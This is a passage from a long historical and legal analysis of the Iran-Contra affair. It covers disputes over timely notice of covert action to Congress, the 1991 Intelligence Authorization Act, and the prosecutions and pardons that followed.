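The two sides also disagreed about how much of foreign policy belongs to Congress. Robert Turner, a legal scholar (not the former CIA director), quotes the majority's judgment that the officials' view of Congress's role was "without historical or legal foundation". The Constitution says little about the question, but as The New York Review of Books pointed out, it gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and to declare war. Congress also controls federal spending. Selling missiles to a foreign government is foreign commerce on any ordinary reading, and the missiles sold in 1986 came from American stocks.

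Cooper had tried to answer both points. He argued that Congress has power over foreign commerce because many American citizens would trade abroad, and he denied that this power gave it a general share in foreign policy. On funding, he argued that Congress cannot make the president surrender his constitutional discretion in return for money, just as the government cannot make an employee give up constitutional rights in return for a job. This argument holds only if the Constitution already gives the president a right to keep covert action secret from the intelligence committees, which Congress disputed.

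### The minority's defense

In *Minority Report*, Cheney, Broomfield and colleagues defended almost everything the administration had done as legal but criticized much of it as foolish. Six House Republicans and two Republican senators signed the report, but the other three Republican senators on the investigating committees joined the majority.

Their constitutional case relied more on history than Cooper's did. The delegates who wrote the Constitution had lived under a national government too weak to act, and they wanted a president who was effective as well as restrained. Congress may pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers, but Cheney and colleagues denied that this lets it take over the president's implied powers. They pointed out that Congress could not abolish the Supreme Court's power to strike down laws, even though the Constitution does not explicitly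 grant that power.

They did accept that Congress had broad powers over money. Congress could ban all spending on a particular covert war, as it had in Angola in 1976, or fund covert operations one at a time. But once it had given the president a contingency fund, they argued, it could not insist on notice in the very rare cases where he had a legitimate reason to withhold it. Yet if Congress can refuse to create the fund, it isn't obvious why it can't create one on condition that the president reports how he uses it.

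The minority wrote that the administration "simply did not trust the Congress to keep secrets" and, unfortunately, had good reason. They offered this as context rather than justification, and proposed reforms to deter leaks. They also blamed the executive branch for leaking. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, did not keep the secretaries of state and defense fully informed, apparently in part because administration officials who disliked a policy had leaked in the past. Those leaks weaken the case for treating Congress as an unusual risk.

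The minority thought Reagan's concern for the hostages was compassionate but "disproportionate". They had more sympathy for his reluctance to speak in early November 1986. American officials were still talking to Iran through new, more promising contacts and had some reason to hope that more hostages would be released.

They also relied on the precedent that President Carter had withheld notice of operations for three to six months during the earlier Iranian hostage crisis. They considered Reagan's decision "essentially equivalent", though Reagan had waited about 11 months. But Carter's operations came before section 501 became law and had definite endings, whereas Reagan's kept failing and starting again.

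Cheney and his colleagues aimed much of their argument about Nicaragua at Congress itself. They complained that it had used "vaguely worded and constantly changing laws" to impose a policy on which its members could not agree. Congress had attached the strictest Boland amendment to a spending bill of about 1,200 pages, and a veto would have shut down the government within three weeks of the 1984 election. In the minority's view, officials hid what they were doing because they feared that Congress would tighten the restrictions, not because they thought they were breaking the law.

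They also argued that Congress had deliberately left the NSC out of the 1980 law's duty to report, and that the majority was therefore wrong to find a violation in the contra operation. If they were right, a president could avoid the duty by moving an operation from the CIA to his own staff. The majority read section 501 as covering covert action by any government agency, which fits the law's purpose much better.

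The complaint about the Boland amendments is partly fair. A president should be able to veto a major foreign policy restriction without shutting down the government, and clearer laws would have made the staff's excuses harder to believe. But neither point excuses the false answers, as Cheney and his colleagues largely accepted. They thought Reagan should have vetoed the amendment anyway, and called it "self-defeating" to try to sustain such an important program by deceiving Congress.

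They were almost as critical of the silence about Iran, which had lasted for "a length of time that stretches credulity". They still considered it legal, and believed the Constitution required that it stay legal. They wrote that a president who waits too long and cannot justify the delay can expect "a stiff political price". Reagan did suffer politically, but only because a Beirut magazine published the story.

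Cheney developed these views further in a paper he produced about 14 months later. According to the journalist Charlie Savage, the paper went beyond the legal arguments to defend a stronger presidency on pragmatic, "real world" grounds.

### The Tower Commission's diagnosis

The Tower Commission reported in February 1987, well before the congressional committees. It focused more on how officials had made their decisions than on the constitutional boundary. The president already had a system for reviewing covert action, in which his advisers could examine a proposal, lawyers could check it and somebody could record the decision. The commission thought his officials had failed to use it.

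The unwritten approval of the first missile sales and the January 6 finding, which Reagan signed by mistake, both support this view. According to Bruemmer and Silverberg, the CIA's internal group for reviewing covert actions did not examine the Iran operation at its start or while it was under way.

The commission also took a more moderate position on notice than either side in Congress. It thought the administration could arguably have delayed telling Congress about the first shipment, when officials expected the hostages to be released soon. But after that shipment failed to free them all and one plan gave way to another, the commission thought officials should have told Congress. They could have done so between plans, when no release was under way.

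This is a sensible way to apply the word "timely", because it ties the delay to a particular danger and ends it when that danger passes. But the commission's explanation of the affair is incomplete. Officials sometimes skipped procedures out of haste or carelessness, but Poindexter and Oliver North also had reason to avoid a review that might have stopped them. The procedures the commission wanted officials to follow were also mostly the president's own, so he was free to waive them.

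### Which delays the law allowed

Nearly everyone in this dispute agreed that the 1980 law allowed some delay. They disagreed about what could justify it, with the majority accepting only a lack of time and Cooper also accepting a need for secrecy. They also disagreed about whether Congress could constitutionally ban delay altogether. Bruemmer and Silverberg considered that question unresolved in 1988, and the 1980 law could not settle it because Congress had deliberately avoided such a ban.

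The case against Reagan is much stronger on the narrower question of whether the law allowed this particular delay. The Congressional Research Service infers from the duty to inform the full committees afterwards that Congress intended only a short period of extra secrecy. Eleven months of repeated failure is hard to reconcile with that, and even the minority thought Reagan had waited too long. But the law didn't specify a number of days, so a lawyer could still call the delay legal without contradicting its text.

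Cooper's theory does much less to justify what officials told Congress in November 1986, because he was defending a choice about *when* to inform the committees. Once officials began to brief congressional leaders, the law required the president to inform the committees "fully" and explain why he had not done so earlier, and a false account of the 1985 shipments met neither requirement.

### The shipments without a prior written finding

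A president can give Congress late notice of an operation he has properly authorized, so the missing findings raise a separate question of whether each shipment was properly authorized. The answer differs from one shipment to another.

Cheney and colleagues were probably right that the 1974 law did not require a finding for the Israeli deliveries of August and September 1985, since the CIA had no part in them. Reagan's own directive did call for a written finding, but a president can make exceptions to his own directives. Cheney and his colleagues quoted another of Cooper's memos to that effect, in which he argued that an activity the president authorizes cannot meaningfully "violate" an executive order. (Whether the deliveries broke the arms export laws is a different matter. The minority conceded that there was a "respectable" argument that they did, though only technically.)

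The HAWK flight of November 1985 is harder to defend, because the CIA helped with it. The minority called the agency's role trivial, saying that CIA officers mostly referred North to the agency's airline, which flew the missiles as a commercial job at the Enterprise's expense. The minority also said that the law did not require a written finding, and cited evidence that Reagan had approved the shipment orally.

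Bruemmer and Silverberg rejected the view that this was an ordinary commercial flight, since CIA stations abroad had actively helped and the purpose was to influence a foreign government while hiding the American role. They concluded that the CIA should have obtained a finding first, and that its officers had also broken an internal rule requiring the director's approval before they helped the White House. These conclusions carry extra weight because the article generally defends the agency.

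The claim of oral approval doesn't make the November flight lawful either. Reagan could hardly have found the CIA's operation important to national security without knowing about the agency's part in advance, and no one has shown that he knew. The flight is therefore the clearest breach of the finding requirement in the Iran operation. Reagan's directive of October 1987 said that future findings could not authorize operations retroactively.

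### Why no court ruled on the delay

Hardly anyone was in a position to bring this dispute to court. The 1980 law set no penalty for late notice, so a prosecutor could not charge an official simply for failing to notify Congress. A private citizen would have struggled to show that the delay had injured him. Members of Congress had a better claim to an injury, but they couldn't sue over an operation they didn't know existed, and by the time they learned of it, an order to notify them would have achieved little.

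Judges were also reluctant to hear suits by members of Congress about foreign policy. In 1983 a federal district judge dismissed a challenge to the contra program that House members had helped bring, ruling that it raised a political question for the other branches to settle.

Bruemmer and Silverberg observed that if a president can test whether a notice law is constitutional only by violating it, his critics can accuse him of failing in his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. He therefore has good reason to avoid a public test and rely on an internal legal opinion, which officials can follow for years without any judge reviewing it.

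In a 1988 article, *Why the President (Almost) Always Wins in Foreign Affairs*, Yale law professor Harold Koh treated the affair as an example of a wider pattern. He argued that presidents almost always win because they take the initiative, Congress usually goes along, and courts usually tolerate the result. He partly blamed Congress for passing badly drafted laws and lacking the will to enforce them. *The New York Review of Books* made a similar argument more harshly, blaming "presidential aggrandizement, congressional fecklessness, and judicial connivance".

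The dispute over notice fits Koh's account well. Congress left "timely" undefined in 1980 to avoid a confrontation with Carter, which allowed Reagan's officials to supply their own meaning. Without a court ruling, they could keep using it even after the majority had rejected it. The president did not win in every sense, since Congress's objection to his silence had political force once it became public, as his "stiff political price" shows. But the legal disagreement remained unresolved, and Bruemmer and Silverberg warned that if a future president ordered another covert action without notice, the CIA might be "caught in the middle".

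## The fight over a 48-hour deadline and the 1991 law

Before the Iran-Contra investigators published their report, President Reagan promised Congress faster notice of covert action. In August 1987 he wrote to the Senate intelligence committee that "in all but the most exceptional circumstances" his administration would give notice no later than two working days after an operation began. Conner describes the letter as a reply to recommendations that the committee's chairman, David Boren, and vice chairman, William Cohen, had sent to the White House in July.

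Reagan followed this with an internal directive on October 15. It banned retroactive findings, required every finding to be in writing with a detailed justification, and barred the national security adviser and the NSC staff from conducting covert action. It also required prior notice unless the president directed otherwise, in writing, under his constitutional authority. If he did, a group of senior officials would review the delay every ten days. William Webster, by then the CIA director, testified that these reviews would keep any delay to the "absolute minimum".

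Members of Congress saw that the group could keep renewing a delay indefinitely. Reviews by the president's own advisers would hardly have helped in January 1986, when Reagan overruled two of his most senior cabinet members who objected to the Iran sales. The directive was also not a statute, and Reagan had not followed his own 1985 directive when he approved the first missile sales.

### The 48-hour bills

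Cohen, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 1987 to put the new rules into a statute and add a fixed deadline for notice. The Senate passed it 71 to 19 on March 15, 1988, and the House intelligence committee approved a similar bill in May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the House bill required notice before an operation began, except in rare cases, and always within 48 hours of the president's approval.

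That was stricter than the two working days in Reagan's letter, because the bill's deadline ran from the president's approval and the letter's ran from the start of the operation. If a president approved an operation on a Friday and the CIA began it a week later, the bill would have required notice by the first Sunday. The letter would have let him wait until the Tuesday after the operation began, eleven days after he approved it.

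The full House never voted on the bill. Reagan was certain to veto any strict 48-hour limit. The Senate's margin was large enough to override him, but the bill's supporters could not get the two-thirds majority they needed in the House.

The constitutional objection to the deadline came from the Justice Department's 1986 opinion on the Iran sales, which held that the president may sometimes delay notice on his own authority. If so, Congress could not take that authority away by statute. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) partly answers this objection. The committee distinguished gathering information, where restrictions might interfere with the president's "eyes and ears", from covert action, which is a way of carrying out foreign policy. It argued that because Congress can refuse to fund covert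 action, it may attach conditions to the money. But the committee also conceded that no statute can reduce a power the Constitution grants, and that only the courts can say for certain whether the Constitution allows the president to delay notice.

The practical objection to the deadline was that a foreign partner might refuse to help if the president had to tell Congress. Opponents of the deadline usually cited the rescue of six American diplomats from Tehran in 1980. Conner reports that Canada, which was hiding them, would help only if President Carter did not inform Congress, and Carter kept silent for more than three months. Under a 48-hour rule, he would have had to break the law, break his word to Canada, or persuade the Canadians to let him tell a few congressional leaders.

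This was a real drawback, and supporters of a deadline had no complete answer to it. But an exception for the Canadian rescue would probably also have covered the Iran arms sales, because both presidents could say that American lives depended on secrecy and on people abroad who might back out. A fixed deadline would at least have barred Reagan from delaying notice through one failed delivery after another. Most members of Congress had also forgiven Carter, so a president who missed a deadline for an equally good reason could probably have expected the same.

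### President Bush's letter

The committees tried again in 1989, asking Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, to reject the Justice Department's opinion. His administration at first stood by it. After nine months of negotiation, Bush wrote to the Senate committee on October 30, 1989, that he expected to give prior notice "in almost all instances" and notice "within a few days" in the rest. He wrote that he would base any longer delay on "authorities granted this office by the Constitution".

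The letter was a limited concession. Bush wrote that he *anticipated* giving notice within a few days, but he kept the right to wait longer and didn't reject the opinion. He also spoke only for himself, so the letter would not bind later presidents. The Senate committee still accepted it and took the 48-hour deadline out of its bill, hoping to get the rest of the reforms enacted, but the House put them off for another year.

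### The pocket veto

Congress passed the reforms in the last days of its 1990 session, as part of the annual bill authorizing money for the intelligence agencies. The administration had said Bush would sign it, but on November 30 he refused. Because Congress had adjourned, he could kill the bill by leaving it unsigned (a pocket veto), and members could not override him. According to Conner, no president had vetoed an intelligence authorization bill before.

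His main complaint was the bill's definition of covert action, not the notice rule. The definition included any "request" by the United States that a foreign government or private citizen conduct a covert action on its behalf, so a request would have needed a finding and a report to Congress. The committees wanted to stop officials from avoiding the rules by having others do the work, as the NSC staff had done with the contras.

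Bush (1990), in *Memorandum of Disapproval for the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, called the clause dangerously vague. He argued that a diplomat discussing a sensitive project with an ally would not know when the conversation became a reportable request, and that foreign governments might avoid some subjects altogether. The two committee chairmen had written to him the day before that they did not mean the clause to cover preliminary talks about whether another government was willing or able to help.

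Bush had a point about the wording, since the chairmen's explanation was in a letter and not in the bill. But the assurance he offered instead was narrow. He said it remained his policy that "our intelligence services" would not ask third parties to do what an executive order forbade the services to do themselves. Taken literally, this would not have covered the 1984 request for Saudi money, because the request came from the White House and the main obstacle to aiding the contras was a ban passed by Congress, not an executive order.

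Bush also objected to the explanatory statement that House and Senate negotiators had attached to the bill. They wrote that the president could withhold prior notice only in "exigent circumstances", and that "in a timely fashion" now meant within a few days. Bush argued that this reading was unconstitutional because it allowed no exceptions. He had used the phrase "within a few days" himself, but only to describe what he expected to do.

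### Bargaining over a sentence

The committees were in a weaker position when they returned to the bill in 1991. Iran-Contra had dropped out of the news, and the Gulf War had made Bush extremely popular. The veto had not cut off the agencies' money, because Bush had already signed the defense spending act that funded them. The committees insisted that the agencies also needed a separate authorization, and the White House chose not to contest this.

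Boren and Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, worked out most of the compromise. It dropped the request clause and kept the phrase "in a timely fashion" in the statute. The remaining dispute was over how the committee's report should explain that phrase.

White House papers filed with Rademak's *Letter to Senator Murkowski on Timely Notice Report Language* (1991) show how closely both sides read that explanation. In an early version, the committee wrote that the phrase "should itself be interpreted to require notice within a few days". The White House objected, and the committee wrote instead that Bush's *intention* to give notice within a few days was "the appropriate manner to proceed". Boren then proposed adding that this was also consistent with the committee's understanding of the phrase. Senator Frank Murkowski told Scowcroft that these few words should win over certain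 Democrats.

A draft reply for Scowcroft to sign explains why the White House cared how "timely" was defined. If it meant a few days, a president who waited longer on constitutional grounds would be violating the statute. Scowcroft's staff thought officials could then be investigated under the Independent Counsel law, which Lawrence Walsh was using at the time to investigate Iran-Contra. They believed that if "timely" kept its 1980 meaning, a president could assert his constitutional authority and still comply with the statute. The White House counsel, Boyden Gray, wanted a Justice Department opinion on the new wording before anyone advised Bush whether to veto the bill again.

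Scowcroft's draft described the duty under the 1980 law as no stricter than the Constitution would permit. This description is hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's 1980 report, which said expressly that the law's constitutional reservation did not limit the duty to report afterwards. His claim that the 1980 law set no deadline of a few days was better supported.

The Senate committee included Boren's words in its own report, but Conner notes that the negotiators' final report attributed this reading only to a majority of the negotiators. That report, the House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), came out on July 25. The House approved the compromise on July 31 by 419 votes to 4, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > House > Vote 228* (1991). The Senate then approved it by voice vote, and Bush signed it on August 14.

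### "In a timely fashion", again

So Congress reenacted the phrase that had caused the trouble, and it remains in section 3093(c) of the U.S. Code.

Bush and the negotiators agreed on what should normally happen but disagreed about what the law required:

| Question | Bush's reading | The 1991 conference report |
|---|---|---|
| How soon should notice come if there was no prior notice? | He expected to give it within a few days. | A majority of the negotiators believed that "timely" meant within a few days. |
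| Can the president wait longer? | Yes, if he relies on his constitutional authority. | Only if the Constitution in fact gives him that authority, which Congress cannot settle. |
| Is the 1986 Justice Department opinion right about the statute? | His 1989 letter promised to be sensitive to Congress's concerns but did not reject the opinion. | The negotiators said that keeping the phrase did not mean they agreed with the opinion. |

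In *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, Bush (1991) said he was pleased that the notice provision made no substantive change to existing law and that Congress had accepted his letter without adding restrictions. A future president's lawyers could cite the statute's unchanged wording and Bush's interpretation of it against the negotiators' report. Britt Snider, the Senate committee's general counsel, told Conner that in these negotiations "the political concerns overruled the legal concerns."

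The 1980 law opened with a reservation for constitutional authorities. The Senate committee dropped it because experience had shown that such language could "invite evasion". A president can still claim that the Constitution lets him delay notice, but he can no longer cite the reservation as Congress's acknowledgment of that power, which had been one of the executive branch's better arguments.

### What the act changed about findings

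The rest of the act was a bigger success for the committees. Conner counts nine major provisions, five of them almost identical to recommendations by the majority of the Iran-Contra investigators. Many of the provisions were already in Reagan's directives, but a president can't waive a statute.

The written finding is the clearest example. The Senate committee wanted to prevent a subordinate from claiming later, with no evidence but his own word, that the president had approved something orally. The committee also required the president to identify an operation's foreign policy objectives so that officials would not invent them afterwards. The act bans retroactive findings, so no president can lawfully sign one, as Reagan did after the HAWK flight.

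If the president expects to use third parties, the finding must disclose this, but it doesn't have to name them. The committee expected members to ask for the names when they needed them. The finding must name the agencies taking part, except those that give only routine help, such as refueling an aircraft.

In 1981, Reagan extended the finding requirement beyond the CIA by executive order, but his National Security Council (NSC) staff ran the contra supply operation without a finding. The 1991 act covers all "departments, agencies, or entities" of the government, and the Senate committee stated that this included the Executive Office of the President. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new rules would apply to the NSC.

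Congress also defined covert action in a statute for the first time. Bush called the definition "unnecessary" and said he would keep the armed forces' "historic missions" in mind when applying it. The definition excludes traditional diplomacy, so a later administration might have tried to describe an arms sale as a diplomatic contact. The Senate committee anticipated this and wrote that using a private citizen as an intermediary could be ordinary diplomacy, but that the secret sales to Iran had gone well beyond it.

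Removing the request clause left a gap in the definition. The Senate's 1991 bill would have covered third parties acting on behalf of the United States and under its control, and the committee would have treated significant American funding as enough to meet that test. The final definition refers only to activities "of the United States Government". Members could still argue that this covers a foreign operation under American direction, but the argument is much harder to make when an official only suggests an operation and another government pays for it and runs it.

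The rule that a finding may not authorize a violation of "any statute" also has a large gap. The Senate committee explained that a limit on one government program would not necessarily apply to another. For example, a restriction on the Pentagon's open arms transfers would not stop the CIA from secretly transferring weapons it had obtained from the Pentagon under the Economy Act. Reagan's officials used this route in 1986 to get around the arms export laws, so the rule might not have stopped them. The committee said that any such case "deserves intense scrutiny", but members can scrutinize only the operations they know about.

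Another clause requires the president to tell the committees about any significant change to a covert operation and any significant new undertaking under an existing finding. It covers operations that expand beyond their original findings, as the contra program did when the CIA armed Eden Pastora. The clause puts the main idea of Barry Goldwater's 1984 agreement with CIA director William Casey into law and makes the president responsible for notifying the committees. The harbor mining would almost certainly have qualified as a significant undertaking.

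### Money and notice

The ban on spending without a finding now covers every agency and applies to funds "otherwise available" to an agency as well as appropriated money. The Senate committee said that this included third parties' money if an agency could direct how they spent it, even if the agency never held it. Oliver North's control of the Enterprise's Swiss accounts closely fits that description.

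But spending on covert action still doesn't generally depend on telling Congress. The Senate committee wanted notice early enough for members to give advice, because their private discussions had to replace the public debate that usually precedes a major foreign policy decision. It warned that a president who waited until just before an operation began to notify Congress would defeat this purpose.

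Notice to the Gang of Eight remained available as well. The Congressional Research Service quotes the 1991 negotiators as reserving it for operations of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life", and they expected the executive branch to limit knowledge among its own officials just as strictly. (Congress tightened the Gang of Eight rules in 2010.)

### The 48 hours that are in the law

Section 3093 sets a 48-hour limit for writing a finding, which people easily mistake for the deadline that Congress gave up. If the United States has to act immediately and there is no time to prepare a written finding, the president may decide orally, provided that somebody makes a written record at the time. Officials must then turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours of the decision.

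For example, a president might approve an emergency operation by telephone at noon on Monday. An aide would have to write down the decision then, and a written finding would be due by noon on Wednesday. Neither step would notify Congress. If the operation began on Monday afternoon without prior notice, the president would have to report to the committees "in a timely fashion", a vague standard to which the 48-hour limit would not apply.

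Even Conner seems to mix up the two limits. He lists a "strict 48-hour reporting requirement" among the features of the bill Bush vetoed in 1990, though he also says the Senate committee had removed the deadline for notice by then. A law on AI safety vetoes could leave the same gap if it required the president to record an override within two days but didn't say when Congress must see the record.

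The table below sets the main evasions of the 1980s against the law as it now stands.

| What officials did | The clause that now applies | Closed or open? |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan approved the first missile sales in 1985 without a written finding. | The president must put every finding in writing, within 48 hours in an emergency. § 3093(a)(1) | Closed |
| He signed a finding for the HAWK flight after it had taken place. | A finding cannot approve past actions, apart from emergency decisions that somebody recorded at the time. § 3093(a)(2) | Closed |
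| The NSC staff ran the contra supply operation in place of the CIA. | The rules cover every department, agency and entity. § 3093(a) | Closed |
| The staff used private companies and money from outside the budget. | The finding must disclose that third parties will take part, and the spending ban covers any funds an agency can direct. §§ 3093(a)(4), 3094(c) | Mostly closed, though the finding need not name the third parties |
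| Officials got other governments to help the contras with their own money. | Congress dropped the clause on requests, and the definition covers only activities "of the United States Government". § 3093(e) | Largely open if the other government keeps control |
| Officials moved the Iran sales from the export law to the Economy Act. | A finding cannot authorize a breach of any statute, but the Senate committee accepted that the export limits might not apply. § 3093(a)(5) | Open |
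| The CIA stretched its 1981 finding, and gave Congress too little detail about the harbor mining. | The president must report significant changes and undertakings. § 3093(d) | Mostly closed, but the executive branch decides what is significant |
| Reagan ordered the CIA director not to report the January 1986 finding. | The president must personally ensure that Congress receives notice, and the old constitutional reservation is gone. § 3093(c)(1) | Partly closed, since he can still claim constitutional authority |
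| He kept that finding from every member of Congress until the press exposed the sales. | He must report "in a timely fashion" and give his reasons for the delay. § 3093(c)(3) | Open, because the law sets no number of days |
| John Poindexter destroyed the December 1985 finding. | The chairman of each intelligence committee must receive a signed copy. § 3093(c)(4) | Closed once the president gives notice, but not before |
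| Officials gave the committees false answers. | The committees can demand documents about covert action. § 3093(b)(2) | Open, since the section sets no penalty for lying or for failing to report |

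## Prosecutions, reversals and pardons, 1988 to 1992

The notification law carried no criminal penalty, and the Office of Independent Counsel classed its requirements among the "civil laws" that limit what presidents do abroad. Lawrence Walsh, whom a panel of judges had appointed as independent counsel in December 1986, therefore had to charge officials with other offenses: false statements, perjury, obstruction, withholding information from Congress and destroying documents.

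Walsh also took the bolder step of charging a conspiracy. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that many of the laws broken in the affair carried no criminal penalties, but that legal analysts thought he could charge a conspiracy to violate them. In March 1988 a grand jury indicted Oliver North, John Poindexter, Richard Secord and Albert Hakim, and the first count accused them of conspiring to defraud the United States. The Office of Independent Counsel's *The Operational Conspiracy* summarizes the charge as deceitfully supporting a war in defiance of Congress, using the Iran arms sales to raise money for North and Poindexter to spend, and endangering the effort to free the hostages.

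The Justice Department filed a brief supporting North's attempt to have this count thrown out, but Judge Gerhard Gesell upheld it. His ruling meant that officials could commit a crime by conspiring to subvert laws that had no penalties of their own. Still, the charge, the broadest in the affair, required deceit, and none of its three parts accused the men simply of failing to report the Iran sales.

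### Fourteen defendants

Walsh charged 14 people and convicted 11, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions*. Seven pleaded guilty and juries convicted four, but appeals courts overturned two of the jury convictions. Of the remaining three defendants, President George H. W. Bush pardoned two before trial, and a judge dismissed the case against the third.

The eight best-known officials fared as follows.

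| Defendant | Charges or convictions | Sentence | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver North, NSC staff | A jury convicted him in May 1989 of aiding the obstruction of Congress, destroying documents and accepting an illegal gratuity. | Suspended three-year prison term, two years' probation, $150,000 in fines, community service | An appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990, and Walsh dropped the case in 1991. |
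| John Poindexter, national security adviser | A jury convicted him in April 1990 of conspiracy, obstruction and false statements. | Six months in prison | An appeals court reversed the convictions in 1991. |
| Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor | He pleaded guilty in March 1988 to four misdemeanor counts of withholding information from Congress. | Two years' probation, $20,000 in fines, community service | Bush pardoned him. |
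| Elliott Abrams, State Department | He pleaded guilty in October 1991 to two misdemeanor counts of withholding information from Congress. | Two years' probation, community service | Bush pardoned him. |
| Alan Fiers, CIA | He pleaded guilty in July 1991 to two misdemeanor counts of withholding information from Congress. | One year's probation, community service | Bush pardoned him. |
| Clair George, CIA | A jury convicted him in December 1992 of false statements and perjury before Congress. | None | Bush pardoned him before sentencing. |
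| Duane Clarridge, CIA | A grand jury indicted him in November 1991 for perjury and false statements about the HAWK shipment. | None | Bush pardoned him before trial. |
| Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defense | He faced four counts of perjury and false statements. | None | Bush pardoned him before trial. |

Thomas Clines, a businessman who had hidden income he earned through the Enterprise, was the only defendant who went to prison. He was sentenced to 16 months for tax crimes unrelated to Congress.

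### Secrets the administration would not release

The conspiracy count never reached a jury. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a defendant must say before trial which secrets he wants to disclose, and the judge decides which of them matter to his defense. The government can then release them or offer a substitute, such as a summary. If it refuses to release them and the substitute is inadequate, the judge may dismiss the charges.

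The Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North* describes how this procedure nearly overwhelmed the case. In December 1988 Gesell ruled that the trial would require the names of certain Latin American countries and officials, as well as intelligence reports that had informed senior officials of the arms sales. The agencies refused to release this material. Walsh sent Attorney General Richard Thornburgh press reports and a book to show that much of it was already public, and offered to argue his case in person. Thornburgh didn't acknowledge the offer. The agencies' representatives met in the White House Situation Room without Walsh and decided to let the charges fail if necessary.

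Walsh then gave up the conspiracy count and a count of stealing government property, both of which depended on the intelligence reports. In return, the Justice and State Departments tacitly agreed to let him name the countries, so that he could try North on the remaining charges. Gesell dismissed the two counts in January 1989.

North was partly to blame for the difficulty, because he had listed huge quantities of secrets without explaining their relevance. Gesell found that North had shown "deliberate disregard" for the court's orders and limited him to 300 classified documents. Substitutes did work for some of the evidence, and at the trial a 42-page statement of facts replaced secret documents about deals with foreign governments to support the contras.

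The law gave the attorney general the final say on disclosing classified information, even though the administration had asked for an independent counsel because it had a conflict of interest. A grand jury had charged Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, with obstruction and false statements, but a judge dismissed the case in November 1989 because Attorney General Thornburgh blocked the disclosure of classified information relevant to the defense. An appeals court upheld the judge's rulings. A trial over a secret AGI project would face the same difficulty if the administration that ran the project could decide which evidence to release.

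### Lies told under orders

North went to trial on 12 counts. He admitted lying to Congress and shredding documents, so the jury mainly had to decide whether he had acted with criminal intent. He compared himself to "a pawn in a chess game being played by giants" and said his superiors had known about and approved everything he did.

The jury acquitted North on nine counts, including all those about the false letters of 1985 and his false answers to the House intelligence committee in August 1986. It convicted him for his part in the cover-up of November 1986, for tampering with documents, and for accepting a home security system that Secord had paid for. Gesell thought the jurors had noticed how many others were escaping punishment and had given him the benefit of the doubt. The acquittals show how hard it can be to convict a subordinate for lying to Congress when his superiors wanted him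 to lie.

### How immunity undid the convictions

North's three convictions failed on appeal because of testimony he had given to Congress in 1987. He had invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself, so the investigating committees compelled him to testify under *use immunity*, which barred prosecutors from using his testimony, or anything derived from it, to convict him of the crimes he described. Walsh had warned the committees in January 1987 that immunity could create "serious--and perhaps insurmountable--barriers" to prosecution.

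North testified for six days on live television. Walsh's staff had to avoid hearing any of it, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that prosecutors must prove that all their evidence came from independent sources. They sealed some witnesses' statements before the hearings and told grand jurors not to watch. Poindexter told Congress that he had destroyed the December 1985 finding, but Walsh's staff were so well insulated that they did not learn this until North described it at his own trial in 1989.

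The prosecutors couldn't stop witnesses from watching North's congressional testimony on television. Gesell told each witness to testify only from personal knowledge. He accepted that some had probably refreshed their memories by watching North, but he thought this was harmless as long as they told the truth.

On July 20, 1990, the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the judges gave the example of a witness who has forgotten an event, hears a defendant describe it under immunity, and then testifies about it against him. His testimony might be perfectly true, but the government would still be using the defendant's own words to convict him. The court therefore ordered Gesell to examine the witnesses' evidence, line by line if necessary. (It also reversed the conviction for destroying documents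 outright, partly because the jurors had not been told to agree on which act he had committed.)

Walsh appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case. When Gesell held the new hearing in September 1991, McFarlane testified that North's appearance before Congress had "colored" his own evidence at the trial. Walsh agreed to drop the charges.

The same problem ended Poindexter's case, with North as the witness. North had watched Poindexter's immunized testimony and studied it while preparing for his own trial, and he told the judge he could not separate his memories from what he had heard. The trial judge thought North was lying out of loyalty to Poindexter. The D.C. Circuit held in *United States of America v. John M. Poindexter* (1991) that the judge's disbelief was not enough to uphold the convictions, because the prosecution had to prove that the immunized testimony had not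 influenced North. The prosecution had not proved this, so the court reversed all five counts.

Chief Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented in North's case, warned that the ruling made it "virtually impossible" to try anyone who had testified to Congress under immunity. It let witnesses friendly to a defendant weaken the prosecution just by saying they weren't sure where their memories came from. But the majority was right that a defendant needs protection even when the evidence is true. Millions of people had watched North testify, so prosecutors could hardly have kept the promise of immunity while calling any witness they liked.

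Congress had good reason to want quick answers about a president who was still in office. But it granted North and Poindexter immunity over Walsh's objections, and as a result his prosecutions of them failed and both men escaped punishment.

### Lying and the obstruction statute

The court also reversed Poindexter's two obstruction convictions for a separate reason. The statute punished anyone who "corruptly" obstructed a congressional inquiry, and the judges considered that word too vague to warn an official that it covered lying to Congress. They thought it more clearly described corrupting someone else, such as by bribing a witness to break his legal duty.

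This was a surprisingly narrow reading, but it didn't make lying to Congress legal. The court held that Poindexter could still have been guilty under the false statements law, even though he had spoken privately, without an oath or a transcript. He had argued that applying that law would inhibit private discussion between the branches, but the judges saw no reason to exempt an official who lied to members.

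Congress changed the obstruction law in 1996. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Processes*, "corruptly" now means acting with an improper purpose, which can include making a false statement or withholding information. The change makes it easier to prosecute an official who misleads a committee. But the offense still concerns an existing inquiry, and a secret operation may never prompt one.

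### The pardons of December 1992

The key evidence against Weinberger was his own notes, which he had withheld until Walsh's investigators found them in 1991. They showed that he had known far more about the 1985 arms shipments than he had told Congress. His trial was due to begin on January 5, 1993.

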